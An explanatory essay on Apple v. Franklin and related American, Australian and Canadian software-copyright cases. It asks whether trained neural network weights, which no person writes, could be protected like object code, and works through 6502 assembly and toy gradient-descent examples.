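# Apple v. Franklin and the legal status of trained model weights

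## What do a compiled program and a trained model consist of, and what can the law protect?

In *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation* (1983), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright can protect a program in the binary form that a machine runs, even when the program is permanently stored in a chip. The same issue now arises for the weights of neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image generators. Weights are the numbers that determine what a network computes, and an automated process called training sets them. In both kinds of dispute, a company copies a file of numbers meant for a machine, not human readers, and a court must decide whether the company took anything protected. Much of the argument depends on where the numbers came from.

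### How source code becomes object code

People write programs as source code, in a language that people can learn to read. A processor, the circuit that carries out a program, accepts only object code, which consists of binary instructions. The Third Circuit described three levels of language, with an example of each. In a high-level language such as BASIC, "GO TO 40" sends the computer to line 40. In assembly language, short labels stand for single machine instructions, such as ADC for "add with carry". Machine language uses only 0 and 1, and the instruction 01101001 makes an Apple II add two numbers and save the result.

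The court's last two examples are one instruction written at two levels. The Apple II ran on a processor called the 6502, and masswerk's *6502 Instruction Set*, a reference table for that chip, lists the code for every instruction. ADC followed by a literal number has the code 69 in hexadecimal (base 16), which is 105 in ordinary notation and 01101001 in binary. The next byte holds the number to add. A program called an assembler looks up each label in such a table and writes out the code. Here are three lines that add 2 and 3:

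| Assembly language | Object code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `CLC` | 00011000 | Clears any carry left over from an earlier sum |
| `LDA #$02` | 10101001 00000010 | Loads the number 2 into the accumulator, where the processor does its arithmetic |
| `ADC #$03` | 01101001 00000011 | Adds 3 and leaves the result in the accumulator |

The programmer's three lines determine every bit of the object code, so anyone who assembles them for a 6502 gets the same five bytes. If the second number were in memory, the code for ADC would be 01100101 or 01101101, depending on the form of the address, but the programmer's line would determine that too. The table also works in reverse, so a reader who finds 01101001 where an instruction belongs can recover ADC.

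A compiler does the same job for high-level languages, but it involves more choices. *What Is Copyrightable in Software?* (Duan 2026) gives the example of a tax program with the line `income = wages + interest`. On a simple teaching processor, the corresponding instruction is 128 5 3 4, where 128 is the code for addition, 5 is the memory slot for the result, and 3 and 4 are the slots that hold the wages and the interest. The compiler assigns these slots for the programmer, so different compilers can produce different object code from the same source code. Duan still describes the translation as mechanical, and the addition in the source line remains recognisable in the object code.

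Duan also objects to the common notion that object code is unintelligible, and the examples support the objection. But reading object code is slow, and few people can read long stretches of it. In 1983, according to the Third Circuit, the Copyright Office's own examiners could not interpret it well enough to tell whether it contained copyrightable authorship.

### How training sets a weight

A weight starts as a random number. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes training as a process that modifies these numbers over time until the model predicts more correctly. One step of that process can be written out in a few lines.

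The smallest possible model has one weight and predicts by multiplying the input by that weight. In this illustration, the weight starts at an arbitrary value of 0.5, and the training data contain one example, an input of 2 with a target, or right answer, of 3.

- Prediction: 0.5 × 2 = 1.0
- Squared error: (1.0 − 3)² = 4
- Gradient: 2 × (1.0 − 3) × 2 = −8
- New weight: 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3
- New prediction: 1.3 × 2 = 2.6

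The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight goes up. Here it is negative, so a larger weight means a smaller error, and the training program raises the weight. The 0.1 is the learning rate, which a person picks in advance to control the size of each step. After one step, the squared error falls from 4 to 0.16. A second step brings the weight to 1.46 and the prediction to 2.92, and further steps move the weight closer to 1.5, at which the prediction is exactly 3.

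A large language model repeats this arithmetic for billions of weights over an enormous amount of text. People choose the text, the measure of error and the learning rate, but nobody chose the 1.3 in the example or could have looked it up in a table like the one for the 6502. A reader who finds 1.3 in a weights file learns only that the model multiplies something by 1.3 at that point. Researchers can locate and edit some behaviours inside a trained model, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge, but most of what a model does results from the automated process.

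### The parts of a model

The word "model" often covers several things that a court would have to distinguish. The weights file is the product of training. Henderson and Lemley describe its contents as arrays of numbers, often billions of them, and paraphrase a typical entry: matrix 5 in layer 3 should contain the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on. The file does nothing without inference software, a short program that reads the weights and does the calculations. In the one-weight example, this software is the single instruction to multiply the input by the weight. For real models it is still short, and someone who has the weights can usually rewrite it or switch to another program that reads the same format, although very small differences between programs sometimes affect whether the model works as expected.

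The training code, which computes the errors and gradients and changes the weights, is ordinary source code that programmers write and can read. The training data are the examples, such as the pair 2 and 3 in the toy case, or a large body of web pages, books and other text for a language model. Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç (2024), in *Copyright Law and the Lifecycle of Machine Learning Models*, divide the work into collecting data, organising data, training the model and operating it, because a lawyer can attach a legal question to each stage. Other people own most of the copyright in the text a developer collects at the first stage, but the developer may own the programs that run at the later stages.

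Developers also release the parts separately. A company with an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, but can do so without publishing the training code or data. A company with a closed-weight model keeps the weights file on its own computers and lets customers send questions to the model over the internet. Someone can therefore copy a weights file without access to the training code, and write new software to run it. The law can usually stop that person only by protecting the weights themselves.

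### What copyright protects

Section 102(a) of Title 17, the federal copyright statute, protects "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible medium of expression. According to a 1976 House report, originality does not require novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit. The work must come from its author, though, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist* (1991), which denied protection to the listings in a telephone directory, it must also show at least a "modicum of creativity". The Copyright Office takes authorship to mean human authorship.

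Fixation means putting the work into a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine, for more than a passing moment. The House report adds that the form makes no difference and lists numbers alongside words, notes and pictures. A chip meets this requirement, and a weights file on a disk seems to as well. But fixation does not make something a work. The same report notes that a material object can embody something that is not an original work of authorship, and a file of unprotected numbers would be such an object.

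Section 102(b) excludes from copyright any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", even when it appears in an original work. Much of the rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1880), a Supreme Court case about a book that explained a new accounting system. The author had a copyright in the explanation, but other people remained free to use the system. Under the 1976 House report, copyright in software covers the expression the programmer adopts but not the processes or methods in the program.

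Under a related rule, merger, an expression merges with its idea when there are few or no other ways to express that idea, and copyright then protects neither. For example, the 6502 has exactly one code for adding a literal number with carry, 01101001, so a copyright in that byte would be a monopoly on the operation. Merger is less likely to apply to a program thousands of instructions long, because another programmer can usually get the same result with different instructions.

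A copyright owner can forbid others to copy the protected expression, adapt it or distribute copies of it. The Third Circuit made clear that a program's owner can forbid copying from either the source code or the object code. The owner cannot stop others from independently writing a similar program, or from studying the original and using its ideas.

### What trade secret law protects

Trade secret protection does not require an author. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, a trade secret can be almost any business, scientific or technical information, including formulas, processes, programs and codes, however it is stored. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. A table of random numbers could qualify if it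 met both conditions.

Trade secret law forbids misappropriation, which includes acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage or a breach of a duty of secrecy. It also includes disclosing or using a secret obtained that way without the owner's consent. The law expressly permits reverse engineering and independent derivation. A court can order the wrongdoer to stop and to pay damages, and if the conduct was wilful and malicious, it can award up to twice that amount in additional damages.

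A developer can therefore use copyright and trade secret law against different people. Once a developer publishes its weights, they are no longer secret, so it could rely only on copyright or the contract against a competitor who copies the file in breach of the licence. If an employee instead steals an unpublished file, the developer can sue for theft of the trade secret whether or not the file counts as a work of authorship.

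A patent protects a new invention, such as a machine or a process, once an examiner approves it. Its owner can stop even people who invent the same thing independently. The Third Circuit left the methods behind Apple's programs to patent law, if any law protected them, and treated only the written instructions as subject to copyright.

### Is there a source code for weights?

Copyright in object code has an obvious starting point, because a person wrote the source code. It is disputed whether weights have a comparable one. People can read the training code and the training data, but neither specifies the weights the way source code specifies object code. Each of the five bytes in the 6502 example corresponds to something the programmer typed, but no line of the training code or item in the data specifies a weight of 1.3.

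A slightly larger model shows that the same code and data can produce different weights. The model multiplies each of two inputs, 2 and 1, by its own weight and adds the results. The target is still 3 and the learning rate still 0.1. If the weights start at 0.5 and 0, one training step moves them to 1.3 and 0.4. If they start at 0 and 1, one step moves them to 0.8 and 1.4. Both models now predict exactly 3, but their weight files have no number in common. Separate training runs with billions of weights and random starting values ordinarily produce different files too, even when the finished models behave alike.

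Chance does not fully explain the difference between compiling and training, because a developer who records the random starting values and repeats every operation in the same order can, in principle, get the same weights again. The code, the data and the starting values together therefore determine the weights. Someone defending copyright in weights could add that compilers also settle details the programmer never considered, such as the memory slots in Duan's tax program, and that training is an extreme case of compiling.

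Henderson and Lemley disagree. They grant that developers have considerable control over how a model behaves, but find no fine-grained control over the individual numbers in its weights. They contrast this with object code, which mostly derives from expression that a programmer wrote by hand. Yet in a footnote they define weights as the artifact that describes a "series of instructions" for turning inputs into outputs, which is close to how most people would define a program and makes the comparison with object code tempting.

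The narrow form of the premise, that no human-written text spells out the individual weights, is hard to dispute for a model trained in the ordinary way. But people may still have contributed to those weights in other ways. The premise also doesn't hold for every conceivable weight. In the one-weight model, a person could have skipped the training, divided 3 by 2 and typed 1.5 into the file. The file would look the same, but its number would have come from a person's own calculation.

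## What did Apple v. Franklin decide?

People wrote the programs in *Apple v. Franklin*, and Franklin admitted copying them. The parties disagreed about whether copyright still covers a program once it is stored as object code in a chip, and whether it covers an operating system, the group of programs that manages the computer and lets other programs run on it. On 30 August 1983, the Third Circuit held that copyright covers both. The holding on operating systems was new, while the one on object code repeated what the court had held a year earlier in a case about a video game.

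### Piano rolls and a chess computer

Doubts about machine-readable works go back to the player piano. In the Supreme Court case *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), a music publisher with copyrights in two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", sued a company that sold perforated paper rolls of them. The holes in a roll let air into the mechanism of a player piano and sounded the notes in order. A roll-maker could work straight from the sheet music, marking a hole for each note. The Court regarded the rolls as parts of a machine and found no infringement. It held that a copy of a piece of music had to be a written or printed record in "intelligible notation", and most of the testimony was that even skilled roll-makers could not read a roll as music.

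The decision interpreted the copyright statute then in force, so Congress was free to change the rule. The Court acknowledged that roll-makers might be profiting from music they had not paid for, but left that problem to Congress. Justice Holmes accepted the result only because earlier decisions supported it. He thought anything that mechanically reproduces a composer's arrangement of sounds ought to count as a copy.

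Congress adopted much the same view in the Copyright Act of 1976, which covers works that people can perceive "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". But it postponed the question for computers. Section 117 kept the law on computer uses of copyrighted works as it stood on 31 December 1977 while a commission studied the subject. As a result, a court used the piano-roll rule to decide a dispute about a chess computer in 1979.

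In 1979, the Northern District of Illinois decided *Data Cash Systems, Inc. v. JS&A Group, Inc.* Data Cash sold a chess program in the ROM of a handheld computer called CompuChess, and a competitor then sold a chess computer with an identical ROM. The judge assumed that someone had copied the chip directly, and both sides assumed that the ROM was a copy of the program. But he held that a copy had to be something people could "see and read". He compared the ROM to a building, which is not a copy of the architect's plans. The copyright claim failed, although a claim of unfair competition survived.

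The judge added in a footnote that he would have reached the same result under the 1976 Act, because object code is a mechanical device. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Act's reference to machines. One of his reasons was a proposed regulation on copyright notices, but that regulation describes tapes, disks and punched cards as "machine-readable copies", which weighs against his conclusion.

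### The commission and its dissenters

The commission was the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works, or CONTU. It submitted its report in July 1978, more than a year before *Data Cash*, but Congress did not act on it until 1980.

The CONTU majority's main reason for protecting programs was economic. In *Foundation for the Recommendations*, it argued that a program costs far more to write than to copy. Without some protection, a developer would have to recover the whole cost from the first sale, find a sponsor or give the program away, and few programs would reach the public.

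CONTU's *Scope of Copyright in Programs* contains the legal argument. The majority considered object code a work of authorship, just like source code, as long as enough intellectual labour went into it. An instruction as simple as "apply hook to wall" would not qualify. The majority also said that a program does not become part of the computer that runs it, just as a videotape does not become part of a projector. Each printed character of a program corresponds to a magnetised area on a tape, so someone with the tape can always print the program out again. Copyright would not cover the movement of electrons through the processor, and anyone could write their own program to make a computer carry out the same process.

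In *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, the novelist John Hersey, one of the commissioners, would have protected only the written stages of a program, such as its flow charts. He considered the finished program a "machine-control element" that does a job, unlike printed instructions, which explain to a person how to do it. He compared the program to a cam, a shaped metal part that can guide a drill. A cam may embody intricate instructions: advance quickly while the hole is shallow, draw back to clear the chips, go more slowly as the hole deepens, and stop at a set depth. Its designer may have first written these instructions out in words, but nobody would call the cam a literary work.

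Hersey also thought the comparison with recordings failed, because a record player produces the composer's music, while a computer running a program does work and never outputs the programmer's text. He suggested several points at which Congress could end copyright protection. One was when source code becomes object code. Another was much earlier, when a programmer turns natural language into a formal programming language, which would have excluded most source code too. He also suspected that the Constitution barred protection for works that embody a method of operation.

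He also doubted the economic case. He wrote that in all its hearings the commission had not received one explicit example of program theft that other laws could not deal with. The Copyright Office had registered only 1,205 programs between 1964 and the start of 1977, 971 of them from IBM and Burroughs, at a time when programmers were producing roughly a million programs a year.

Another CONTU member, Commissioner Karpatkin, dissented with Hersey. The vice-chairman, the copyright scholar Melville Nimmer, voted with the majority. But in *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner Nimmer*, he worried that the majority's reasoning would justify copyright in the tangible expression of any original idea, and so turn the Copyright Act into a "general misappropriation law". If protecting all software proved too restrictive, he suggested limiting protection to programs whose output is itself copyrightable.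 This would cover a computer game but not a program that controls a building's heating. The majority objected that it would also protect a text editor but not a program that monitors patients in intensive care.

The cam is a strong example because it shows that a thing can embody instructions without being a literary work. The majority's point about tapes suggests a reply, that people can recover a program's text from a tape but can get only movement from a cam. Nimmer's worry is harder to answer. Weights, like programs, are expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so the economic argument applies to them at least as well, but it also applies to many things that nobody has ever treated as works of authorship.

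### The 1980 amendments

Congress sided with the majority. On 12 December 1980, it replaced the old section 117 and added the definition of a computer program from CONTU's *Recommendations for Statutory Change*: a "set of statements or instructions" for use "directly or indirectly in a computer in order to bring about a certain result". The new section 117 lets the "owner" of a copy of a program make the copies needed to run it or keep a backup. CONTU had proposed giving this right to every "rightful possessor" of a copy.

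Even after the amendments, a program is copyrightable only if it is an original work of authorship, as section 102(a) requires. CONTU's *The Commission and Its Recommendations* likewise asked Congress to confirm protection for programs "to the extent that they embody an author's original creation". This requirement excludes few hand-written programs beyond trivially short ones, but it is a much bigger obstacle for trained model weights, because no person wrote those numbers.

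### The video game case

The Third Circuit had already held that copyright protects object code in ROM before it decided *Apple v. Franklin*, though *Apple* often gets the credit. The earlier case was *Williams Electronics, Inc. v. Artic International, Inc.*, decided on 2 August 1982, and Digital Law Online's *Object Code*, part of a treatise on software law, begins its account there. Nussbaum (1984) wrote in *Software Protection* that *Apple* had helped stabilise the law by protecting all programs, including object code in ROM and operating systems, which fairly describes the decision's effect.

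Williams made an arcade game called Defender, and Artic sold circuit boards that produced a nearly identical game called Defense Command. Artic's version showed the same wrong score for destroying one of the aliens, and its high-score list included the initials of Williams employees. When Williams printed out the contents of both games' chips, more than 85 per cent of the code matched, including a hidden copyright notice.

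Artic did not dispute the copying. It accepted that copyright could protect source code, but argued that a "copy" had to be intelligible to people and meant for them to read. The Third Circuit replied that the statute defines a copy as an object from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work, with a machine if necessary. The court refused to limit infringement to copying a program's text, because that would create an "unlimited loophole" for anyone who duplicated the chip instead. It gave *Data Cash* little weight, noting that the Seventh Circuit had affirmed the decision on other grounds without deciding the question about ROMs.

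### Franklin's copying

When Apple sued in May 1982, it had sold about 400,000 Apple II computers. Franklin had 75 employees and had sold fewer than 1,000 of its ACE 100, a computer it designed to run software written for the Apple II. Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the copying until the case was over.

The suit concerned fourteen programs, four of them in ROM and the rest on floppy disks. Autostart ROM prepared the machine for use when someone switched it on, Applesoft translated BASIC instructions into machine code, and DOS 3.3 controlled the disk drive. Some of the others were much smaller utilities, such as Copy, which copied programs from one disk to another.

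Franklin had changed Apple's programs very little. In Autostart ROM, it altered 8 bytes so that the screen showed "ACE 100" instead of "Apple II". James Huston, an Apple programmer, had put his name inside one program, and the name remained on Franklin's disk. Apple estimated that the programs had taken 46 man-months and over $740,000 to produce, not counting earlier versions.

Franklin's factual defence was that it could not feasibly write its own operating system. David McWherter, later its vice-president of engineering, spent 30 to 40 hours in November 1981 studying whether the company could write its own Autostart ROM program. He concluded that it could not, because the program had too many entry points for its size. An entry point is a fixed location in the operating system that an application can jump to in order to run a routine. If an application displays a letter by jumping to a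 certain address, a rewritten ROM must have a working display routine at that address, or the application will fail. The instructions in the routine can differ from the original, but where entry points are only a few bytes apart, there is little room to vary them.

McWherter's evidence was fairly weak. He never tried to rewrite Autostart ROM, and he conceded that Franklin could probably have rewritten at least four of the other programs, including Copy. Apple introduced evidence that Franklin could have rewritten Autostart ROM and that third parties had written operating programs compatible with the Apple II. A programmer can also get around a crowded entry point by placing a jump instruction there, which takes three bytes on the 6502, and putting the new routine elsewhere.

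The trial court, the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, refused the injunction on 30 July 1982 (*Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corp.*, 1982). The judge had "some doubt" about whether copyright covered the programs at all. He called object code "the machine's language" and said only an expert with a microscope and patience could read it in a chip. An operating system seemed to him, in a sense, part of the machine. He also thought an injunction would devastate Franklin, whereas Apple could withstand a delay. *Williams* was decided three days later, and Apple asked the judge to reconsider in light of it. He refused, and Apple appealed.

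### Object code and ROM on appeal

Judge Sloviter, who had written the opinion in *Williams*, also wrote the Third Circuit's opinion in *Franklin*. She began her argument about object code with the statute's 1980 definition of a program, which covers instructions for use "directly or indirectly" in a computer. Source code has to be translated first, so only object code fits the word "directly". If the definition excluded object code, the word would refer to nothing.

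Judge Sloviter traced the idea that a work must communicate with human readers to the piano-roll case, and found that Congress had rejected it in 1976 with the phrase "with the aid of a machine or device". CONTU's majority had also rejected it, over Hersey's dissent, and Congress had enacted the majority's proposals almost word for word. This history is good evidence of what Congress intended, but it does not show that Hersey was wrong about policy, and the court did not discuss his doubts about the Constitution.

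The trial judge had also wondered whether object code could be a "literary work". The statutory definition includes works expressed in numbers or numerical symbols, and the appeals court said it is not limited to books like Hemingway's *For Whom the Bell Tolls*. The court cited older cases that protected the symbols on exam answer sheets and a code book of invented words for use in cables. On this reasoning, weights can't be disqualified simply because they are numbers. But the definition only describes the forms a literary work may take, and someone must still have created a work.

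The court answered the ROM question in a single paragraph, reaffirming its holding in *Williams* that a program in a chip is fixed. Apple claimed rights only over the program, not over the design of the chip. In *Williams*, the court had addressed the same point by quoting another judge's observation that a copyright in a video game restricts the use of ROMs no more than an author's copyright restricts the use of books.

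### Why an operating system is not a method

Neither party in *Williams* had raised the question of operating systems, so the court had no precedent of its own to follow. Franklin conceded that application programs, such as word processors and games, could be copyrighted. It argued that an operating system could not be, because it was a process, system or method of operation, which section 102(b) excludes from copyright.

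The court replied that Apple was claiming only its instructions, not the method they carry out. If someone wrote a manual in ordinary English on how to start a complicated machine, the author would own the text, but anyone could still start the machine. The court saw no reason to treat an operating system's instructions differently. An application that helps with a tax return and an operating program that translates BASIC both tell the computer to do something, so Franklin's concession about applications undermined its argument.

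Franklin also described the operating system as part of the machine. The court thought Franklin was confusing the program with the object that stored it. Some of Apple's programs were on disks, and one of Franklin's witnesses had testified that an operating system does not have to be in ROM.

Franklin also argued that copyright does not protect purely utilitarian works. The court admitted that some language in *Baker v. Selden*, the case about the accounting book, supports this if taken literally. But in *Mazer v. Stein* (1954), a case about statuettes used as lamp bases, the Supreme Court had found nothing in the statute that denies copyright to an article because of its intended use in industry. The *Franklin* court's "most convincing" reason for rejecting the argument was that the statutory definition of a computer program does not distinguish between applications and operating systems.

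The court's reply to the argument about methods assumes that there is a set of written instructions, which was true of all fourteen programs. The reply works well for text that people have written, because a manual is easy to tell apart from the procedure it describes, and an assembly listing from the operation it performs.

### The test of other possible programs

Franklin's remaining argument was that copyright would give Apple a monopoly on ideas. The court answered with a test it called pragmatic. If someone can write a different program that performs the same function, the original is one expression of an idea, and copyright can protect it. The court said this is essentially the merger rule.

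The result depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the idea. The court said that one of the ideas behind Apple's programs was how to translate source code into object code. Many different programs can do that. A vice-president of the Association for Computing Machinery had told CONTU that there were hundreds of different compilers for translating FORTRAN for some machines. But if the idea is to run the software that people had already written for the Apple II, a competitor has to match Apple's entry points, and fewer programs are possible.

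Franklin argued for this narrower version, and the court rejected it. The court called full compatibility with existing software a "commercial and competitive objective" that had no bearing on the "somewhat metaphysical" issue of whether idea and expression had merged, but it gave little explanation. The trial judge had found that people bought small computers like Apple's mainly for the software and accessories that worked with them, so running existing applications was arguably a large part of the operating system's purpose. Later courts gave functional parts of software less protection.

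The test also has a gap that did not matter in 1983. A court applying it checks whether alternatives exist, but assumes that a person created the program. The two-weight model described earlier could reach the same prediction with two entirely different pairs of weights. Those alternatives count against merger, but they don't show that anyone authored either pair.

### What the court left open

The court reversed the refusal of the injunction and sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider. It did not grant an injunction itself or find Franklin liable. It also did not decide whether Franklin could have rewritten the programs. The trial judge had made no findings on this, and the appeal judges considered the evidence too unclear to decide it themselves, even though Franklin seemed to have conceded that it could have rewritten some of them. *Apple v. Franklin* therefore established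 that operating systems are not excluded from copyright as a class, but Franklin could still try to show that a particular program had merged with its idea.

Franklin could also challenge whether Apple had met the formal requirements of copyright. Apple had deposited eleven of the programs with the Copyright Office in object code. The Office's examiners could not read them, so it registered them under its "rule of doubt". Franklin also argued that Apple had published three programs without a proper copyright notice and had misused its copyrights. The court left these issues to the trial judge.

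The court considered Apple's investment only in deciding whether to grant an injunction. To get one, a company normally had to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The court presumed such harm where a copyright owner had a good case, and added that the threat to Apple's investment and competitive position would have been enough without that presumption. It also refused to protect Franklin from the effects of an injunction, because doing so would let a company build its business on knowing infringement. A model developer could cite the cost of training in the same way, but only after showing that it had a copyright in the weights.

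The appeal court did not have to decide what makes someone an author, because nobody denied that Huston and other human programmers had written the programs. The trial judge had touched on authorship when he suggested that a programmer who works directly in object code thinks more like a mathematician or an engineer than a writer. He was questioning the kind of work programmers do, and the appeal court answered him by holding that object code is a literary work.

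### Apple v. Formula

The Supreme Court never reviewed the decision. Franklin withdrew its petition, and the Court dismissed it in 1984. According to the Computer History Museum, Franklin eventually switched to making handheld computers.

Apple had brought a similar case in the Central District of California, *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Formula International, Inc.* (1983). Judge Irving Hill granted Apple a preliminary injunction four months before the Third Circuit decided *Franklin*. He found nothing in the statute that treated programs differently according to their function in the machine, and the Third Circuit cited his decision in support of its own.

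The Ninth Circuit affirmed the injunction in 1984. The IT Law Wiki reports that the judges relied on *Franklin* and held that copyright covers operating systems if the underlying idea "is capable of various modes of expression". The court rejected Formula's argument that a program qualifies only if it communicates expression to the user when it runs, a limit close to the one Nimmer had suggested in 1978. Two federal appeals courts had now protected programs that work entirely in the background. Courts abroad still had to decide whether copyright protected the same Apple programs under differently worded statutes, as the Canadian Federal Court of Appeal did in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Mackintosh Computers Ltd.* (1987).

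## Is object code protected in its own right or as a copy of its source code?

For ordinary software, the answer rarely affects who wins, because a person wrote the source code and the same company usually owns both versions. It matters much more for model weights. If copyright covers object code only because it reproduces or adapts a text that a programmer wrote, weights can't be protected on the same basis, because they have no such text. If object code qualifies as a work in its own right, weights could be protected without a source text, but a developer would still have to show that someone was their author.

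### Two readings of Franklin

In *Franklin*, the Third Circuit called a computer program a literary work "whether in object code or source code". *Judicial Understanding of Information Technology* (Clarke, 1988) quotes these words as evidence that the American position was already quite clear. It was clear that copyright covered object code, but the court did not explain whether object code was a separate work from the source code or another form of the same work.

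On the independent reading, object code is a work because it meets the statutory definitions on its own. The court's argument about the word "directly" supports this reading, since a computer can use only object code directly. The definition of a program doesn't mention source code, so someone who typed the ones and zeros by hand would have written a program.

On the derivative reading, the work is the program that people wrote, and object code is one form of it. This fits the Third Circuit's description of object code as a translation of source code. Copying object code would infringe because the object code still contains the programmer's work.

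The court had no reason to choose between the two readings, because Huston and other people had written all fourteen programs and both readings led to the same result. The results could differ only for object code that no person had written in any language, and a file of trained weights comes close to that.

### Hardy's six theories

The law professor Trotter Hardy complained in *Six Copyright Theories for the Protection of Computer Object Programs* (1984) that courts had dealt with almost every problem about object code except what kind of work it was. He considered six answers and rejected all but two.

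Hardy rejected independent copyright for object code because it has no human author of its own. All the creativity is in the source program, and a machine does the rest. Treating object code as a translation wouldn't give it its own copyright, because a translator's copyright covers only what the translator adds, and a compiler adds nothing creative. Hardy cited a 1981 case in which the court denied copyright in an Arabic translation of a list of English words because the process was "fairly mechanical", even though people had apparently done it.

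He also considered treating the authors of the source program and the compiler as joint authors. But a compiler's author writes rules for translating, and the object code contains the results of those rules, not the rules as written. CONTU had similarly regarded authorship of a program that composes music as entirely separate from authorship of the final work. On that reasoning, copyright in training code would not extend to the weights the code computes.

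Object code may instead be simply a copy of the source code. A federal court in California said in 1982 that the two versions "are to be treated as one work". Hardy answered with two short BASIC programs that print the numbers from one to nine. One has terse variable names and jumps back to an earlier line, while the other has comments, a descriptive variable name and a different kind of loop. On an IBM personal computer, both produced the same object program. Under the statute, people must be able to perceive a work from a copy of it, with a machine if necessary, but nobody who had only the object program could tell which version the programmer had written.

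This example is less persuasive for Apple's programs. Apple's programmers wrote in assembly language, so a reader can recover much more of the source code from the object code. How much of the source survives depends on the tool. An assembler keeps every instruction in order, and a compiler usually keeps at least the general procedure. Training doesn't carry any lines of the training code over into the weights.

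Another objection to Hardy's argument about the missing author is that a programmer who compiles a program could be the author of the object code too, using the compiler as a tool, just as someone who types a letter is the author of the printed page. Object code could then be protected in its own right. But this reasoning works so easily because the programmer has already specified each step of the program in the source code.

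Both theories that Hardy kept rely on the source program's copyright. Under the first, the copyright owner controls adaptations of the program, even those that could not be copyrighted themselves. Hardy compared object code to records under the old copyright statute, which protected songs but not recordings of them. In *Duchess Music Corp. v. Stern* (1972), the Ninth Circuit nevertheless stopped a company from duplicating records because the songs on them were copyrighted. Hardy thought the court had misread the statute's licensing rules, but the court had since applied the same reasoning to tapes of *Lone Ranger* radio plays, where the plaintiff owned copyright only in the scripts.

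The second argument is that object code retains the "pattern" of its source. An English translation of Jean Genet's novel *The Thief's Journal* had lost its American copyright because the translator missed some formalities. In 1965, a court still stopped a publisher from reprinting the translation, because it reproduced the plot, scenes and characters of the French original. Hardy argued that object code similarly preserves the programmer's selection and ordering of procedures. He admitted that this looks uncomfortably like protecting a process, but answered that programmers can get the same result by different procedures, such as multiplying 156 by 6 or adding 156 six times.

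The plaintiffs in these cases needed copyright in the songs, the scripts or the French novel to have a claim. A developer who relied on either theory would therefore have to name the earlier work that its weights adapt. The training code is a poor candidate, because it describes how to calculate the weights. The training data is no better for most developers, because other people own most of it.

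### The Wombat case in Australia

In Australia, Apple sued Computer Edge, a former Apple dealer, for importing a Taiwanese copy of the Apple II and selling it as the Wombat. The case concerned Autostart ROM and Applesoft, two of the programs in *Franklin*. The Australian statute then had no provisions on computer programs, so Apple had to argue that the source code was a literary work, that the object code in Apple's chips was an adaptation of it, and that the Wombat's chips reproduced the adaptation.

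The trial judge, Justice Beaumont, ruled against Apple in December 1983. He held that neither the source code nor the object code was a literary work, because a literary work had to offer information, instruction or literary enjoyment, and both kinds of code served to control a computer. In May 1984, two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court accepted Apple's argument that the source code was a literary work and the object code was an adaptation of it. Clarke reports that Justice Lockhart called object code "essentially a mechanical translation" predetermined by the source code. He had considerable reservations about whether object code was itself an original literary work, but did not have to decide. Justice Fox held that an adaptation did not have to be a literary work at all, so object code could be protected solely as a derivative of its source code.

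The High Court, Australia's highest court, reversed that decision 3–2 on 6 May 1986, in *Computer Edge Pty Ltd v Apple Computer Inc*. The four judges who decided the point accepted that the source code was a literary work, but the majority would not extend its protection to the chips. Chief Justice Gibbs held that a literary work had to be in print or writing, and that applying the term to electrical impulses in a chip would be a "complete distortion of meaning". He also held, contrary to Justice Fox, that an adaptation had to be a work itself. He held that a reproduction had to resemble the original, and found that the Wombat's chips did not sufficiently resemble Apple's written source code. Justice Brennan agreed on these points and added that 6502 assembly language was a code, not a language, so nobody could translate it.

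The two dissenters, Justices Mason and Wilson, also thought an adaptation had to be a literary work, but they required only that it have a material form, which a chip has. Across all three levels of court, five judges ruled against Apple and four ruled for it.

Justice Deane reached the majority's result differently. He saw the source code as directions to a person operating an assembler, and the chip as the outcome of following them. Someone who follows a recipe or builds a model from instructions does not infringe the copyright in the text. Clarke objected that this misdescribes assembly, because a person does not follow the source code but feeds it to an assembler, which converts it. The objection is sound, so the recipe comparison is weak for object code. It is stronger for weights, because training code sets out a procedure for arriving at the numbers, and the finished file does not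 contain a version of that procedure.

### Australia's new definition

Parliament had already changed the law that the High Court was applying. After Apple lost at trial, the computer industry pressed the government for months, and the Copyright Amendment Act 1984 made computer programs literary works. The Act's definition of a computer program, set out in the High Court of Australia's *Data Access Corporation v Powerflex Services Pty Ltd* (1999), covers an expression of a set of instructions "in any language, code or notation". The instructions must be intended to make a digital device perform a particular function, either directly or after being converted into another code or reproduced in a different material form.

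Object code fits this definition without reference to source code, so Australia moved from denying it protection to recognising it as a kind of work. A program must still be original, which under the 1999 judgment means that it comes from the person claiming to be its author and was not copied from someone else. The judges also remarked that the definition seemed closer to patent law than to copyright, because it depends on the function the instructions perform.

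The database software in *Data Access* used a Huffman table, which compresses data by giving shorter codes to more frequent characters. A program can calculate such a table from the frequencies, so, as with a weights file, nobody has to choose the individual values. A competitor replicated the table by examining its output, and the High Court of Australia left in place a finding that this infringed copyright. A developer could cite the case to show that copyright can cover a file of calculated values, but it would be less persuasive in the United States, where originality also requires some creativity.

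### The chip as a reproduction in Canada

The Canadian defendants had duplicated the chips that held the same two programs. They conceded that Apple had copyright in the assembly-language versions, so the dispute was about whether a chip reproduced them. The Canadian statute gave the owner the sole right to reproduce a work "in any material form whatever". In 1987, all three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal ruled for Apple, each for different reasons.

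Justice Mahoney compared converting the program into machine language to putting a text into Morse code. Someone who knows the code can read the message aloud in the original words. He therefore considered the chip a reproduction of the assembly-language program, and said that copyright in the machine-language version was not in issue.

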